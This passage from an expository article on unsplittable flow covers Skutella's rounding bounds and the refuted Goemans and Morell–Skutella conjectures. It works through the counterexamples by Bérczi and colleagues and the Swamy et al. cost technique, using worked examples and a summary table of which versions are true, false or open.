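Among the terminals whose paths cross an arc a, the rounded demands of all but the one with the largest demand add up to less than the fractional load x(a). Each original demand is less than twice its rounded value, so the original demands of these terminals add up to less than 2x(a). The remaining terminal adds at most D, so the total load on a is less than 2x(a) + D.

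On Rybin's network, the method rounds the demands of 15, 10 and 15 down to 10 each. It removes 5 units from each of the paid paths to t₁ and t₃, which leaves a flow that costs 38. The shared arcs now carry 19, 14 and 9 units, and the third step may raise these loads to at most 20, 20 and 10. Only one routing of the rounded demands stays within these limits and costs at most 38. It sends the demands of t₁ and t₃ along their free paths and costs 30.

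Routing the original demands on these paths also costs 30. It puts 30 units on u-v, where the fractional load is 14, so the excess is 16. Skutella's method therefore finds one of the routings that exceed the conjecture's limit by one unit.

For heavily loaded arcs, Skutella gave a better bound of √2·x(a) + (1 + 1/√2)·D, or about 1.41x(a) + 1.71D. He rounded the demands to powers of √2 and split them into two groups, so that each rounded demand in a group divides every larger one. The finer rounding reduces the multiplier from 2 to √2, but each group can now add its largest demand to an arc.

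The second bound is lower when the fractional load is more than about 1.2D. If an arc has a fractional load of 100D, the first bound allows almost 201D and the second about 143D. The conjecture would have allowed 101D.

A fixed multiple of D is enough for networks in which paths share few arcs. If each path crosses at most m arcs that other terminals can also use, some unsplittable routing costs no more than the fractional flow and changes the load on each arc by at most 2mD. This follows from a rounding theorem that Bérczi and colleagues apply to assigning jobs to machines.

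The proof repeatedly solves a linear program to find the cheapest way to complete the routing while keeping the loads on shared arcs at their fractional values. It discards paths that receive no flow and fixes any path that receives a terminal's whole demand. It drops the load condition on an arc once at most 2m undecided paths cross it, because those paths can change the load by at most 2mD. A counting argument shows that one of these steps is always possible, and dropping a condition cannot raise the minimum cost.

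In Rybin's network m is 3, so this bound is 6D, much more than the network needs. In the three-layer networks that Cho and Wein studied, m is 2 and an allowance of 4D is enough. The bound is not a fixed multiple of D for all networks, because paths can share any number of arcs.

### Turning limits on load into a limit on cost

Morell and Skutella proposed two conjectures about acyclic networks, both limiting decreases in load as well as increases. In the weaker one, some unsplittable routing keeps each arc's load within D of its fractional load. In the stronger one, such a routing also costs no more than the fractional flow.

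Both need the network to be acyclic. A flow defined by its arc loads can include any amount of flow circulating around a loop. An unsplittable routing puts at most the total demand on any arc, so it cannot come within D of a load that exceeds the total demand by more than D. Goemans's conjecture does not need this condition, because removing the circulating flow does not raise any load or the cost.

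The stronger conjecture is also false, because it implies Goemans's. Rybin's network is acyclic and disproves the stronger conjecture directly. The weaker conjecture does not mention costs, but Swamy and colleagues showed that it would have given a cost guarantee with an allowance of 2D. They generalized a technique that Linhares and Swamy developed for spanning trees.

Starting from a fractional flow x, the technique first finds the minimum-cost fractional flow y whose load on every arc is within D of the load in x. It then deletes the arcs that carry no flow in y and applies the weaker conjecture to what remains, which gives an unsplittable routing z within D of y. The load on each arc in z therefore differs from the load in x by at most 2D.

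The technique works on Rybin's network because the weaker conjecture is true for planar networks. The table below shows one possible result, worked out by hand.

| Arc | Original flow x | Cheapest flow y within 15 of x | Routing z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-u | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| u-v | 14 | 29 | 25 |
| v-w | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| s-t₁ | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| v-t₁ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| s-t₂ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| w-t₂ | 4 | 10 | 10 |
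| u-t₃ | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| w-t₃ | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | 58 | 22 | 30 |

The second step ignores costs, so it is not obvious why z costs no more than x. In this example, t₂ has to use its free path because s-t₂ carries nothing in y. If only t₂ used its free path, the routing would cost 60. But u-v would carry 10 units, 19 less than in y, so the second step cannot return that routing. The other three possible routings cost 30, 30 and 0.

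The general proof uses the fact that y is the cheapest flow near x. Since z uses only arcs that carry flow in y, we can take a small step from y directly away from z and still have a valid flow:

y + ε(y − z), for some small ε > 0.

Its loads differ from those of y by at most εD, so they are within (1 + ε)D of x. Shrinking the distance to x by a factor of 1 + ε brings them within D. The resulting flow is

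y + (ε/(1 + ε))·(x − z).

This flow was available in the first step, so it costs at least as much as y. The added term therefore has a nonnegative cost, so z costs no more than x.

The proof needs the limit on decreases because a step away from z raises the load on every arc where z carries less than y. Without that limit, the new flow could be too far above x. The 1999 theorem limits only increases, so this technique cannot yield a cost guarantee from it.

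Swamy and colleagues also use the technique to trade cost against load. If the first step can change loads by at most μD, with μ between 0 and 1, a similar calculation gives a routing within (1 + μ)D of x that costs at most 1/μ times as much as x. With μ = 1/2, loads change by at most 1.5D and the cost at most doubles. This holds unconditionally on planar acyclic networks.

For ring loading, Swamy and colleagues started from Däubel's bound of 1.3D, which ignores costs. They obtained a routing that costs no more than the fractional solution and exceeds its load on any edge by at most 2.6D.

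### The counterexample to the weaker conjecture

The weaker conjecture is false, so the derivation of 2D does not apply to all acyclic networks. Bérczi and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a family of counterexamples, one for each whole number k from 4 upwards. The smallest has seventeen terminals. Five are central terminals, each with the largest demand, 32, and the other twelve are divided equally among four identical gadgets.

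Each of the four gadgets has a left and a right route from the source, and every central terminal can use any of these eight routes. The fractional flow sends 20 units along each route for the central terminals, which meets their total demand of 160.

Suppose an unsplittable routing kept every load within 32 of its fractional value. Two central terminals could not use the same route, because they would put 64 units on an arc with a fractional load of 20. Since there are five central terminals and four gadgets, some gadget would have one central terminal on each of its two routes.

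That gadget's own terminals have demands of 32, 22 and 32 from left to right, and each must also choose the left or right route. The gadget is symmetric, so we can assume that the middle terminal goes left. The other choices then lead to a contradiction:

- If the right-hand terminal also goes left, an arc with a fractional load of 53 carries 32 + 22 + 32 = 86 units, which is 33 too many. It must therefore go right.
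- If the left-hand terminal goes left, an arc on the right with a fractional load of 33 carries nothing, which is 33 too few. It must therefore go right as well.
- With both of them on the right, an arc with a fractional load of 63 carries 3·32 = 96 units, which is again 33 too many.

In every case, some load changes by at least 33, one more than D. For general k, D is 8k and some load must change by at least 9k − 3. The ratio approaches 9/8 as k grows, so this conjecture also fails if its bound is relaxed to cD for any constant c below 9/8. Rybin's network gives the same limit for the cost version, though the calculation is different.

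The second case depends on the limit on decreases. Without it, the left-hand terminal could go left and there would be no contradiction. The network also cannot be planar, because the weaker conjecture is true for planar acyclic networks.

### A scheduling version

Bérczi and colleagues also disproved the weighted carpooling conjecture, a special case of the weaker conjecture. Here, jobs of different sizes arrive in a fixed order, and each must go to one of the machines that can handle it. A fractional plan may divide jobs among machines. The conjecture was that for any fractional plan, there is an undivided plan in which each machine's running total, after every job, differs from its total in the fractional plan by at most the size of the largest job.

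This becomes a flow problem if each machine is a line of arcs leading away from the source. Each job is a terminal with an arc from the line of each suitable machine. Later jobs branch off closer to the source, so the loads along a line are the machine's running totals. Choosing a path to a terminal means choosing a machine for that job.

The smallest counterexample in the family has 24 jobs and 13 machines. The jobs come in four blocks of six, and the largest jobs have size 43. Each block has three machines of its own, and all four blocks share one more. The fractional plan gives the shared machine 27 units from each of two size-43 jobs in every block, or 54 units per block.

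If an undivided plan gives the shared machine both of these jobs, the other four jobs in the block force one of the block's own machines to be at least 44 units above or below its fractional running total. If the plan gives the shared machine at most one of them, that machine falls at least 54 − 43 = 11 units further behind. A plan that avoids the first case in every block therefore leaves the shared machine at least 44 units behind after four blocks. In either case, some running total is off by more than the largest job.

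As the instances in the family get larger, the extra load needed approaches 1.1 times the size of the largest job, which is a weaker bound than the 9/8 from the gadgets. The conjecture is still true when every job can run on every machine.

In the same paper, Bérczi and colleagues prove a theorem in which the error never needs to exceed the largest item. Suppose every link in a network has a nonnegative weight, and we can divide the links into k spanning trees, each of which connects all the vertices without forming a loop. We can then choose the k trees so that the total weights of any two differ by at most the weight of the heaviest link. The proof covers matroids in general, a class of structures that includes spanning trees.

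### Which versions remain possible

The table lists the main versions of the problem. Those that also limit decreases apply only to acyclic networks.

| Change in load | Cost no higher? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| at most D above | not required | true |
| at most D above | required | false |
| at most D above or below | not required | false |
| at most D above or below | required | false |
| at most 2D above or below | not required | open |
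| at most 2D above or below | required | open, but true for planar acyclic networks |
| at most λD above, for some fixed λ | required | open, but λ must be at least 9/8 |

Swamy and colleagues' technique still works if the weaker conjecture holds only with a larger multiple of D. If some unsplittable routing always keeps every load within βD of the fractional load, the technique gives a cost guarantee with an allowance of 2βD. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether this is true for β = 2. If it is, an allowance of 4D would keep the cost down on every network, since removing circulating flow reduces the general case to the acyclic one.

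The technique cannot bring the allowance for all networks below 9D/4, because counterexamples rule out every β below 9/8. Proving that 2D is enough on all networks would therefore require another method.
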